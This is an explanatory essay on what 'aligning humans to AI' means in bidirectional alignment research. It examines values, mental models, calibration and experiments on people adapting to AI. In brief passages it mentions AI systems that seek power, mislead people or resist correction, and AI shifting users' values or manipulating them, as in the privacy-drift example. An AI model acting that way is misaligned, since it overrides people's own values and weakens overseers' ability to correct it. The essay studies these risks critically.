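# What "aligning humans to AI" means in two-way alignment frameworks

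## The two-way framework and its human side

AI alignment ordinarily means making AI systems pursue the goals, preferences or ethical principles that people intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener expressed the worry behind it in 1960, when he warned that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, illustrate the usual approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People write examples of the behaviour they want from a model, then rank several of its outputs from best to worst. Developers train a second model to predict those rankings and use its scores to adjust the first, without changing the people who did the ranking.

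Some researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers, think this leaves out half of the subject. They propose a two-way, or "bidirectional", framework in which alignment includes both AI adapting to people and people adapting to AI. The human-to-AI direction, in which people or societies change, is less familiar and harder to define. "Aligning humans to AI" could mean teaching people how a system works or persuading them to adopt the system's opinions.

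### The complaint against one-way alignment

The fullest statement of the framework is *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a literature review by Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024). They object that researchers in machine learning and philosophy often treat alignment as a "static, unidirectional process", in which only the AI system adjusts and human goals are treated as settled, although people change, partly because of the AI they use. They also point out that some faults appear only in use. In one study they cite, explanations that developers had judged effective did not help people who were trying to find a system's errors.

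The complaints call for different remedies. A developer could address the complaint about stasis by changing only the AI, updating it as its users' values change. Shen and colleagues recommend this, and suggest forecasting how human values may develop so that AI can adapt in advance. Only the complaint about one-directionality requires aligning humans as well.

The charge that alignment research is static was also somewhat too broad by April 2025, when Shen, Knearem and colleagues repeated it in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describing existing research as primarily "AI-centered, static, and unidirectional". A 2024 machine learning paper by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which the tutorial from December 2025 presents, had already included a formal model in which a person's preferences change over time and the AI system influences the change.

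### How the 2024 review chose its papers

Shen and colleagues started from 34,213 records, covering January 2019 to January 2024 and drawn mainly from conferences in HCI, natural language processing and machine learning. A keyword screen of titles and abstracts cut these to 2,136, and a check against written criteria left 411 papers. The lead author coded all 411 and twelve colleagues each coded a share, so every paper had two coders. Once the team had settled the framework, two people again coded each paper against it and agreed 78 percent of the time, not corrected for chance.

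The finished framework has four research questions, which divide into 11 sub-questions and 27 "dimensions", or groups of topics. On the AI side, the first question is which values people want AI to have and how they specify them, and the second is how developers build those values in. On the human side, the third question is how people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI, and the fourth is how people and society change their behaviour in response to it. The human side has five of the sub-questions and 13 of the dimensions, so by these counts the two sides are nearly equal.

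The selection was less balanced. A paper qualified if it could help answer any of six screening questions. Four concerned values in AI systems: which ones, how to quantify them, how to build them in, and how to serve different groups. One concerned how people understand and evaluate AI alignment, and one concerned interfaces for collaboration. None concerned whether using AI changes what people want or value. The team excluded voice assistants, wearable devices and work on emotion, and it took little from psychology, a likely source of research on value change. It later added papers from AI ethics conferences to fill gaps, for example on regulation. Shen and colleagues report that AI's influence on behaviour, social relationships and society remains largely unexplored, but some of that gap is probably due to how they selected papers.

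### What the human side contains

In the 2024 wording, the human-to-AI direction "investigates human cognitive and behavioral adaptations to AI" and supports people in "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to AI advancements". These people include those who never use AI but are affected by it. Shen and colleagues set a condition of success for the AI half, that the system's values match those of humans, but none for the human half. A person can do each of the four activities well or badly. For example, an employee can adapt to a chatbot by learning to catch its errors or by no longer looking for them.

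Sorted by what changes, the entries on the human side describe four different changes in a person and one in society.

| What changes | Place in the 2024 map | Typical entries |
|---|---|---|
| What a person understands | Third question | AI literacy, training courses, explanations of outputs |
| How a person judges | Third question | Trust, reliance, ethical concerns, audits of deployed systems |
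| How a person acts | Fourth question | Writing prompts, delegating tasks, designing with AI, learning from AI tutors |
| What a person values | No dimension of its own | Passing mentions under AI's effects and future research |
| Institutions and social norms | Fourth question | Regulation, education, workplaces, public acceptance of AI |

Understanding depends on a person's mental model, their working picture of what a system does, can do and cannot do. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up every answer in a database has a wrong mental model, which a good explanation can correct. The better a mental model is, the better it predicts what the system will do.

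Judging involves trust and reliance, which are easily confused. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is letting a system's output determine what one does, regardless of how one feels about the system. Calibrated reliance means relying on the system where it is right and on oneself where it is wrong, so it can require relying on the system less as well as more.

Shen and colleagues introduce the research on critical thinking about AI by writing that people need to "calibrate their mental models to be more aligned with AI". On its own, this could mean that a person's picture of the system should match how it performs, or that a person's thinking should move closer to the system's. These are different aims, because a person can understand a system accurately and still reject its conclusions. The details favour the first reading, since Shen and colleagues want people to base their confidence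 in a system on its capability and track record.

Changes in how people act have been studied the most. The review found many studies of prototypes and techniques for working with AI, most of which assumed that the AI was an assistant less capable than the person.

Changes in what people value are the hardest to find. In justifying the framework, Shen and colleagues write that AI use influences thinking and behaviour, which in turn alters people's values. Their example is a study of AI assistance in writing, which by their account found changes in how people perceived writing, how they went about it and how well they performed. None of those is a value in the sense the review adopts. In their agenda for future work, they call AI's impact on human values uncertain and ask for it to be examined continuously. They give a reason to suspect that values shift, but no measurement of a shift.

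### Values as the goal

The absence matters because values have a special place in the framework. Drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, Shen and colleagues compare six possible goals of alignment. An AI system could do:

- what a person instructs
- what the person intends
- what the person's behaviour shows they prefer
- what they would want if they were rational and informed
- what is in their interest
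- what their values require

They choose values, meaning that AI systems do what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. Since people differ, they want AI to answer to a plurality of values, and they concede that which values to specify and who selects them remain open problems.

A preference, by contrast, is a ranking of particular options, and it may or may not express a value. The review gives three reasons against making preferences the goal. People prefer some things that harm them. They have preferences about how other people should live. And preferences adapt to circumstances, so someone with few options may come to prefer whatever is available. The last reason may also apply to values, which become a less reliable guide if they adapt to the technology people live with.

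The team took its definition of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, lists five features of values on which he finds wide agreement: they are beliefs; they concern desirable end states or ways of behaving; they transcend specific situations; they guide how people select or evaluate actions, people and events; and each has a rank among the person's other values. Security and independence meet these criteria, but thirst and a preference for blue ties do not. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, adds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions and notice them mainly when an action brings values they cherish into conflict.

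The definition in the 2024 review reproduces only four of the five features. It leaves out rank, which the review covers separately later. Rank is a natural place to look for a value shift, meaning a change in what a person values that AI use has at least partly caused. Someone may still value both independence and security but start to put security first. They will then choose differently in many situations, even though they have neither gained nor lost a value. Schwartz measured such priorities by asking people to rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance), and summarised results from 25,863 respondents in 44 countries. Unlike a question about which of two chatbot answers a person liked better, such ratings could show a reordering if they were collected before and after a period of AI use.

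Schwartz also holds that people acquire their values through socialisation and their own experience. Outside influence shapes everyone's values, so a change in someone's values is not wrong merely because an AI system influenced it.

The review's extension of Schwartz's theory is harder to defend. Shen and colleagues add a fifth group, "Desired Values for AI Tools", to his four broad groups of values. It consists of usability and human-likeness. Schwartz would class a wish that a chatbot be easy to use as an attitude, because it concerns one kind of object. The distinction matters for the human side of the framework. A person who learns a chatbot's limits and expects less of it has corrected a mental model, but counting expectations of tools as values would make this a change of values.

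This kind of loose usage is common in the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) analyzes 94 alignment papers using a rubric drawn from anthropology, philosophy and other social sciences. It starts from the complaint that researchers have neglected the basic questions of what human values are and whose values AI should follow.

### Adapting the party whose values are the goal

If AI should match human values, it is odd to speak of aligning the humans as well. Suppose a person values privacy and uses an assistant that records everything they tell it. The developer could make the assistant keep less, the person could find out what it records and stop confiding in it, or the person could gradually stop minding. Each of these ends the conflict. Agreement, the degree to which a person's judgement or values match the system's, rises as much when the person stops minding as when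 the developer changes the assistant. But when the person stops minding, the values that the assistant was supposed to match have changed to fit the assistant.

The 2024 definition mentions cognitive and behavioural adaptation but not changes in values. It can be read to mean that people change what they know and do in order to serve values that remain their own. Much of the research agenda fits this reading. Under the heading of aligning humans to AI, Shen and colleagues call for interfaces that draw out people's values more fully, tools that let people verify AI outputs, and training for people who must spot and stop risky AI behaviour. All of this would give people more control over AI systems, and drawing out someone's values does not require the person to change.

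This reading is hard to reconcile with the complaint about stasis. The review argues that values evolve through AI use and that developers should keep AI up to date with those changes. A system could then shift its users' values, and its developers could update it to fit the shifted values. Each step would count as alignment in one direction or the other. The review's section on safeguarding "co-adaptation", the mutual adjustment of people and AI, addresses AI systems that seek power, mislead people or resist correction, but it gives no test for telling a welcome change in a person's values from an unwelcome one.

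### From "to" to "with"

The wording of the human side has changed since 2024, but the change matters little. The review used the phrase aligning humans "to" AI, which suggests that people move towards a fixed AI system. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS paper that argues for the framework, uses "with", which sounds more mutual. By the December 2025 tutorial, the AI half had also changed to "Align AI with Humans", and the human side still listed the same four activities, including "adapting to AI advancements".

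The word "societal" is a more substantial addition. The 2024 review already included helping society adjust, but it named only cognitive and behavioural adjustment. In the position paper, Shen and colleagues add societal adaptation as a third kind. A new law or a school's policy on chatbots can then count as human-to-AI alignment, even if no individual has learned anything or changed their mind.

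The tutorial covers more of what can go wrong. Shen and colleagues list four roles that people play in alignment: designers, overseers, collaborators and "subjects", who are vulnerable to persuasion, bias and manipulation. They also ask which preferences a system should serve when its actions can influence those preferences. However, the tutorial's definition of the human side does not rule out manipulation.

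A 2025 workshop on two-way alignment at ICLR, another machine learning conference, drew more than 100 submissions, and a session at the HCI conference CHI filled its room. In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, which announces a follow-up, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) call for "empowering humans to critically engage with, recalibrate, and evolve alongside AI systems". Unlike "recalibrate", "evolve alongside" doesn't imply a standard to calibrate against, so it would cover a population that had come to value whatever its AI systems were built to promote.

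## What makes a change in a person count as alignment

A phrase like "evolve alongside" is hard to interpret partly because "alignment" can mean three things: a relation, in which two things match; a process, in which one thing moves towards another; or a norm, by which one thing ought to conform to another. For example, a watch and a radio time signal may match, which is the relation. Someone may turn the hands of the watch until it matches the signal, which is the process. The norm is that the watch should be corrected if the two disagree.

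Only the norm determines which side should change. Researchers who speak of aligning AI to people usually have all three uses in mind: the system should match human values, training moves it towards them, and any remaining mismatch is a fault in the system. In human-to-AI alignment, people also change and may end up matching the system, but a mismatch is not obviously a fault in the person.

### Matching a computer's words

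People can align with machines in the symmetric sense, and this is often harmless. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004), the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that people in conversation come to share ways of representing language, largely automatically. They define two speakers as aligned at some level, such as vocabulary or grammar, when both have the same representation at that level. Their main example is a game in which two players in separate rooms look at the same maze and tell each other where they are. Some pairs came to describe the maze as a network of paths ("two along, two up"), while others described it as a set of shapes, such as an L on its side. Neither description is right or wrong, and it doesn't matter which player used it first.

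Pickering and Garrod acknowledge that people can also communicate without thinking about a situation in the same way. One player could think of the maze as shapes while keeping in mind that the other thinks of it as paths. Pickering and Garrod consider this "wildly inefficient" between two people, but a good mental model of an AI system requires something close to it.

People also adopt the words of a computer, as Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) found in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*. In five experiments, participants took turns with a partner naming pictures and picking out the one the other had named. The researchers told participants that the partner was either a person or a computer, but every reply came from a script, so only the participants' beliefs differed. Participants tended to repeat their partner's words in both typed and spoken dialogue. They did so more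 when they believed the partner was a computer, and more when the researchers had made the computer look less capable.

The effect can be large. In their review of this research, *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010) describe an earlier experiment of theirs. Participants named an object twice by its usual name, such as "bench", and their partner then used an unusual but acceptable name, such as "seat". When participants named the object again, they switched to the partner's word 67 percent of the time if they thought the partner was a computer and 15 percent of the time if they thought it was a person. They didn't need to switch, since they had already seen on screen that the partner understood "bench".

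Another experiment in the review varied only the start-up screen. Some participants saw a "Basic version" with a 1987 copyright date and others saw an "Advanced version: Professional edition". The program behaved identically for both groups and made no errors. Participants still rated the advanced version as more competent, and they copied the basic version's words more. Closer matching therefore went with a worse mental model, since the participants who matched the program most underrated it.

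A person can have good reason to refuse alignment even when it only means using the same words as someone else. A person gives up nothing by saying "seat" instead of "bench", but some words carry a judgement. The 2010 review mentions advocates on opposing sides of the abortion debate who refuse to adopt each other's terms, "fetus" and "unborn child", because adopting the other side's term would concede part of the argument.

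### Who moved

The finding that people copy computers more than they copy other people may not hold for current AI. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, argue that people copied computers more because they believed computers were poor at language, and that few people believe this of language models. They cite a study of spoken dialogue in which people copied a partner's sentence structure less when they believed the partner was artificial.

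They also draw on Blevins (2026), who in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* studied real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages. Blevins used a measure that gives each side its own score. For a speaker B replying to a speaker A, and a feature *t* such as a negating word, the score is:

P(B's reply contains *t*, given that A's message did) − P(B's reply contains *t*)

Suppose 30 percent of a user's replies contain a negating word, but 38 percent do when the chatbot message before them contains one. The user's score is then 0.38 minus 0.30, or 0.08. The chatbot's score is calculated the same way with the roles swapped, and the two scores can differ.

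For common nouns in English, users scored 0.141 and ChatGPT scored 0.442. People talking to each other in two older collections of conversations scored between 0.10 and 0.13. Users therefore adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, and ChatGPT adapted far more. Some of ChatGPT's noun score probably comes from staying on the topic of the user's question. But it also scored about twice as high as users on function words, such as articles and prepositions, which depend less on topic. The conversations involved GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are now old models.

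A symmetric measure, which gives the same result when the two systems are swapped, cannot reveal this kind of difference. Researchers who study "representational alignment" often use one. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) defines the term as the degree of agreement between the internal representations of two systems, "whether biological or artificial". To calculate it, researchers measure how far apart each system places every pair of items, such as images, and then correlate the two sets of distances.

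In that study, two AI agents, a speaker and a listener, communicated about images. The study scored the agents against each other and each agent against the original image data. Both scores are needed because two agents can agree with each other while both represent the images badly. The same could happen to a person and a chatbot that have adapted to each other.

*Co-Alignment* (2025) treats mutual adaptation as an achievement in itself. On a shared navigation task, its method, in which both partners adapt, succeeded in 85.5 percent of trials, compared with 70.3 percent for methods in which only the AI adapted. It also produced "230% better mutual adaptation". The human partners were simulated, so the results are limited evidence about real people. Unlike navigation success, mutual adaptation has no standard outside the two partners, because they can adapt to each other and still go wrong.

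The paper acknowledges that AI systems that shape human behaviour raise an ethical problem. Its method includes a "KL budget", a numerical cap on how far one probability distribution can move from another, but it accepts that a technical bound is not enough to decide how much influence is appropriate. The cap limits how much a person changes, but it treats a small change for the worse the same as an equally small change for the better.

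### Which side is at fault

Philosophers use "direction of fit" to describe which side is at fault when a mind and the world disagree. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record could contain exactly the same words, but if both say butter and the man bought margarine, the man's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote.

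Like the detective's record, a belief is wrong when it doesn't match the world. Desires are more like the shopping list, so someone who lives on a noisy street and wants a quieter one has not made a mistake about the street.

In 1994, Michael Smith restated the distinction in terms of how the two states behave. Roughly, a belief that something is true tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is false, while a desire for it to be true tends to last and to move the person to make it true. Sobel and Copp gave counterexamples in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001). A driver on a hot, dry road sees what looks like a puddle but still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants a team to win, but the desire fades once the team starts losing. Sobel and Copp conclude that direction of fit cannot explain what beliefs and desires are.

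This conclusion poses little problem for the question of alignment. Sobel and Copp agree that different norms apply to beliefs and desires, since evidence bears on whether a belief is rational and practical reasons bear on whether a desire is. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) goes further and argues that direction of fit should itself be understood as a matter of norms. Knowing which norms apply to what has changed is enough to judge a change in a person.

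A belief about an AI system should match the system. Someone who thinks a system is right 90 percent of the time, when it is right 70 percent of the time, expects 10 errors in 100 answers and gets 30. A developer could close the gap by improving the system, but until then the person's estimate is wrong and they should lower it. Checking a large enough sample of answers would show how accurate the system is.

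People have no such duty to make their values fit the system. Suppose again that a person values privacy and their assistant records everything. The person gives privacy a weight of 0.8 and convenience 0.2, while the assistant acts as if the weights were 0.3 and 0.7. The gap on privacy is 0.5. It falls to zero if the developer moves the assistant to 0.8, if the person drifts to 0.3, or if both move to 0.55, so an agreement score is the same in all three cases.

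The outcomes are very different for the person. Suppose storing all the person's messages takes away one unit of privacy and adds one unit of convenience. By the person's original weights, this is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, a loss. If the person drifts to the assistant's weights, it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The assistant is storing the same messages as before, and the person has learned nothing new about the storage, so it looks better only because the person's weights have changed.

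A mismatch between a person's value and a system's behaviour gives the person no reason to change the value, but it does not oblige the assistant to do whatever its user wants. Kissine (2007), summarising the philosopher John Searle, notes that when a desire goes unmet the world is at fault "at least from the viewpoint of this subject". Someone who wants help reading a neighbour's email has a desire with the usual direction of fit, but is not entitled to the help.

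### Calibration as the standard

Some HCI researchers now count a change in a person as alignment only if it meets a standard. In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) set out five parts of alignment between people and AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf: specification, process, evaluation, adaptation and recalibration. Recalibration is their version of the human-to-AI direction. They treat human adaptation "not as alignment in itself", and count it as improved alignment only when a person's expectations, mental model and reliance become calibrated to what the system can do, how it behaves and where its limits are.

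Long and Chilton give the example of a user who tells a flight-booking agent that a more distant airport is fine if it saves at least $100. After several successful bookings, the user assumes that the agent will remember this rule. If the agent can't reliably keep preferences from one booking to the next, the user has adapted to the agent but now understands it less well. They suggest that the agent should tell the user that the preference applies to this booking only and has not been saved.

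A user who trusts an AI more, checks it less and delegates more to it is not necessarily better aligned with it. Someone who stops reading full itineraries and reads only the booking summaries may have learned that the summaries are accurate, or may have become careless. Long and Chilton want design to support "informed and revisable calibration".

*SPEAR* is a position paper and reports no experiment. Long and Chilton list five things that using an agent can reshape: expectations, trust, mental models, practices and the limits of what people delegate. They do not list values. A person who knew exactly what an agent records and relied on it only where it performs well would meet *SPEAR*'s standard of calibration to the system's capabilities, even if they had lost their concern about being recorded.

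Facts about a system also don't fully settle how to use it. If an agent gets one booking in twenty wrong, a traveller with a flexible week may reasonably skip checking its bookings, while someone flying to a funeral should check them. Both have the same accurate belief about the agent, but they differ in how much an error would matter to them. A standard for reliance therefore has to account for the person's goals as well as the system's record.

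### Can beliefs and values be separated?

This assumes that beliefs can be distinguished from values, which there are good reasons to doubt. Schwartz, whose definition the two-way framework adopts, counts values as a kind of belief. If people should revise their beliefs to fit the world, perhaps they should also revise their values to fit it, and the world includes AI systems.

Experience with AI also seems to change what people know and what they care about together. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) connects two-way alignment with "criteria drift", Shankar and colleagues' term for the way users' standards change as they interact with a model's outputs. For example, an editor grading a chatbot's summaries might at first want them as short as possible, but after thirty summaries prefer longer ones that keep the original's caveats. The editor may have learned that short summaries drop caveats,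 or may have come to care more about accuracy. Probably both happened, and the editor might not be able to say how much each contributed.

A single thought can contain both a belief and a desire, as the objection says, but the same standard need not apply to both. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare discuss whether one mental state can have both directions of fit, using the belief that racism is wrong. Someone who holds this belief wants there to be less racism, not to change whether racism is wrong. The belief and the desire therefore concern different things, even if they always occur together. Similarly, the thought that an assistant is intrusive includes a claim about what it stores and an objection to its storing that much. The assistant's logs could refute the claim but not the objection.

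Similar reasoning applies to Schwartz's definition. If values are beliefs about what is desirable, whether they are correct depends on what is actually desirable. An assistant's use of a privacy weight of 0.3 is not evidence that 0.3 is the right weight. A chatbot might give its user a good argument for caring less about privacy, but then the argument is the reason to change, and it would be just as good coming from a friend or from an assistant that acted on a weight of 0.8.

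The reply does not settle every case. The editor's change of standards may stay mixed however carefully anyone examines it. It then matters more whether the editor can notice the change and return to the earlier standards than how the change is classified.

### Three questions to ask of a change

None of these works sets out a general test for when a change in a person counts as alignment, but their arguments can be combined into one. It consists of three questions:

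- What changes: a belief about the system, a way of acting, or a value?
- Against what standard is the change an improvement?
- Can the person inspect the change and reverse it?

What changes in the person limits which standards can be used to judge the change. The standard for a belief about a system is the facts about that system. The standard for a way of acting is how well it serves the person's own ends, given those facts. The participants who switched from "bench" to "seat" were apparently trying to make themselves understood, but the computer already understood them, so the switch brought no improvement. The system's own behaviour cannot be the standard for a value. Someone who calls a change of values "alignment" has to name some other standard, or the word means only that the person and the system now match.

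The third question matters because people often change without deciding to. In another of Long and Chilton's examples, an employee lets the agent charge a personal card once because the company's payment account is unavailable. The agent proposes the card again on later trips, and the employee accepts because it is convenient. Soon the employee is routinely advancing money to the company and claiming it back. Long and Chilton would have the agent mention that the company account is working again and ask whether to switch back. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes "value checks" for people as well as AI systems, since each will adapt to the other.

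A reversible change is not necessarily an improvement. The traveller who wrongly expects the agent to remember could drop that expectation at any time, but it is still wrong. Changes in values are also harder to reverse than payment settings. A person who has drifted from 0.8 to 0.3 on privacy will use their present values to judge whether to go back, and by those values nothing is wrong. To check the change properly, they need something from before it to compare with, such as a record of how they once ranked privacy and why.

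## Understanding how an AI system works

Improving a person's mental model of an AI system is the least disputed form of human-to-AI alignment. The person updates their mental model using information about the system, such as an explanation of an output, a training course or a demonstration of its mistakes. The standard for accuracy is the system's actual behaviour, so a researcher can test the updated mental model by asking the person what the system will do next and then running the system.

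Researchers who study explanations call this measure "simulatability," meaning how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the output and the explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan and gives low income as the reason. Forward simulation is easy here because the explanation strongly implies the refusal. It is harder to predict whether the system would still refuse if the applicant earned $5,000 more, and a person who can do this reliably has learned something about the system's threshold.

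People often need to predict only whether a system's answer will be wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) counts this ability as part of understanding a model. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They scored the replies for calibration and discrimination.

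To measure calibration, they sorted the replies into groups by stated confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all replies) × |average confidence − share of answers that were correct|

One of the models, GPT-3.5, got 55 percent of its 350 questions right. Someone who gave every answer a 55 percent chance of being right would have a calibration error of zero but wouldn't know which answers to check. Discrimination measures how well someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that they give more confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

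The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6 on discrimination. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

### A true picture or a shared one

The 2024 review's phrase "more aligned with AI" could cover both predicting a system's answers and giving the same answers, but a person can do the first without the second. For example, a radiologist who knows that a scan-reading program misses hairline fractures can look at a scan that shows one, predict that the program will report no fracture, and still judge that the bone is broken. The radiologist understands the program but disagrees with it, and would have to miss the fracture to read the scan as the program does.

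Only the prediction is plainly a matter of calibration to the program. The judgement that the bone is broken has to match the bone.

Other passages in the review support this sense. Shen and colleagues write that people need to compare their mental model of the AI with "their own mental model" to judge whether it is behaving rationally and ethically. If people changed their own model to match the AI's, the AI would always pass. Shen and colleagues also want people to adjust their confidence when "the AI is not aligned with humans". The sensible response to a misaligned system is usually to trust it less, not to become more like it. Yet they group these studies under the heading "Re-Calibrating Cognition to Align with AI", and a designer who read only that heading could reasonably think the goal is for people to agree more with AI.

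An experimenter can separate understanding from agreement by asking participants the right question. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) told participants to predict a "robot's" answers, not to state their own beliefs. If they had asked participants for the correct answers and counted matches with the robot's, they would have measured agreement.

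### What the robots have inferred

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) was an early use of the two-way term. In its experiment, the human side of alignment consists entirely of understanding the robots. A human commander plays a game, guiding three robot scouts across an unknown map. The scouts have competing goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. At the start, the game gives the commander a weight for each goal, and the weights add up to 100 percent. In some versions, one goal matters far more than the rest. The scouts do not see the weights and have to infer them.

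In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts' program assumes that accepted routes are more likely to fit the weights than rejected ones. It also assumes that the commander is trying to teach and so tends to choose the replies that correct the scouts' estimate most.

Yuan and colleagues randomly divided 135 participants into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals. Another also saw a one-sentence reason for each. The third saw the proposals, the reasons and fuller explanations, which covered the drawbacks of each proposal and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing.

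The researchers then compared rankings of the goals using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau between the scouts' ranking and the true one was 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief reasons and 0.5 with full explanations. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the scouts ordered three out of four pairs of goals correctly. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

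Full explanations helped users understand the scouts. In the second half of the game, users who received them were the best at identifying the scouts' current weights. Users who saw only proposals were no better at this by the end than at the start. Trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the gain in understanding.

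The scouts are supposed to move their estimate towards the user's weights, and the user is supposed to learn what the scouts currently estimate, even when they are wrong. Suppose the user's mission is to save time, but the scouts have concluded that resources matter most. A user who knows this rejects the next detour to pick up gold. A user who began to care more about gold would also bring their weights and the scouts' estimate closer together, but would be abandoning the mission.

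Yuan and colleagues describe the process as "anchored by the user's true value", but they fixed that value themselves by assigning the weights and keeping them on the screen, so the experiment could not have detected a value shift. Weights for a single game also differ greatly from values in Schwartz's sense, which hold across many situations. Still, the experiment is a working example of two-way alignment that doesn't require the person's values to change.

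### Learning to think like AlphaZero

People sometimes have good reason to think as an AI system does. The chess program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught some of its ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

Familiar chess terms may not describe a chess program well. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. To predict such a system closely, a person may first have to learn some of its concepts,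 so thinking like the system can help them understand it accurately.

Schut and colleagues therefore looked for concepts without starting from human labels. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, most of them zero, that satisfies this condition at each step of a line of play:

*v* · *z*(chosen line) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected line)

Here *z* is the network's internal activity in a given position. Roughly, AlphaZero's preferred line has more of the concept than the alternatives do. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it improved the play of a weaker version of AlphaZero, a test that eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also required each concept to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

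The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players improved from 25 percent to 47 percent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The study had only four players and no untaught comparison group, so it is weak evidence about how much they learned. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players may just have started looking for stranger moves.

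In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, drew a black pawn forward to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance exposed the black king. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still come out ahead, but without the pawn on h6, White would be losing.

A grandmaster can accept this idea without trusting AlphaZero. The rules of chess determine who wins, and Elo ratings, which are calculated from results, put people and programs on one scale. The grandmasters also wanted to win before they saw any of AlphaZero's moves, and AlphaZero gave them a new way to pursue that goal.

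However, the experiment did not apply that standard directly. It counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the score measures agreement. Agreement is a reasonable stand-in for skill here because AlphaZero plays better than any human. But a player could also score points by copying one of AlphaZero's mistakes, or by guessing its move without being convinced by it. Schut and colleagues did not measure whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards. They also point out that AlphaZero aims for optimal play, while human players can exploit an opponent's limited skill, time or energy, so AlphaZero's best move may not be the best one for a person to play against another person.

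Many questions that people ask chatbots have no equivalent of winning a game. If a chatbot and its user reason differently about whether a lie was acceptable, no result will show who reasons better. If the user comes to reason like the chatbot, agreement between them rises whether the user has learned something or has only been persuaded.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied how people read an AI's moral reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one scenario with an image, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. The researchers had planted an error in the reasoning for many of the scenarios. Participants reported an error 69 percent of the time when the reasoning contradicted itself, 66 percent when it included an invented detail, 39 percent when it skipped a step, and 16 percent when it was sound.

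Trust in the system correlated with agreement with its verdict at 0.82, and people who reported an error tended to agree less and trust less. The correlations don't show whether agreement made people less watchful or whether noticing an error made them disagree. Planted contradictions and inventions lowered both agreement and trust, while skipped steps lowered them only slightly. People can thus catch some faults in an argument without an outside standard, but an argument that leaves something out may still persuade them.

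### Explanations that raise confidence more than accuracy

Even where a clear standard exists, an explanation can make people more confident in their understanding of a system without improving that understanding much. Hong and Roth showed 28 participants a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it and a changed version of the question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the changed version. The participants then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer also shown. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Random guessing would be right half the time, and their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700.

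Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The study is also small and used an old model. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve people's predictions, but a gain of two percentage points is weak support for that. The AI judges they also tested gained much more, about 15 points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker. On the items that people had also judged, an AI judge made the same prediction as the human only about 60 percent of the time, so gains by AI judges are a poor guide to what people have understood.

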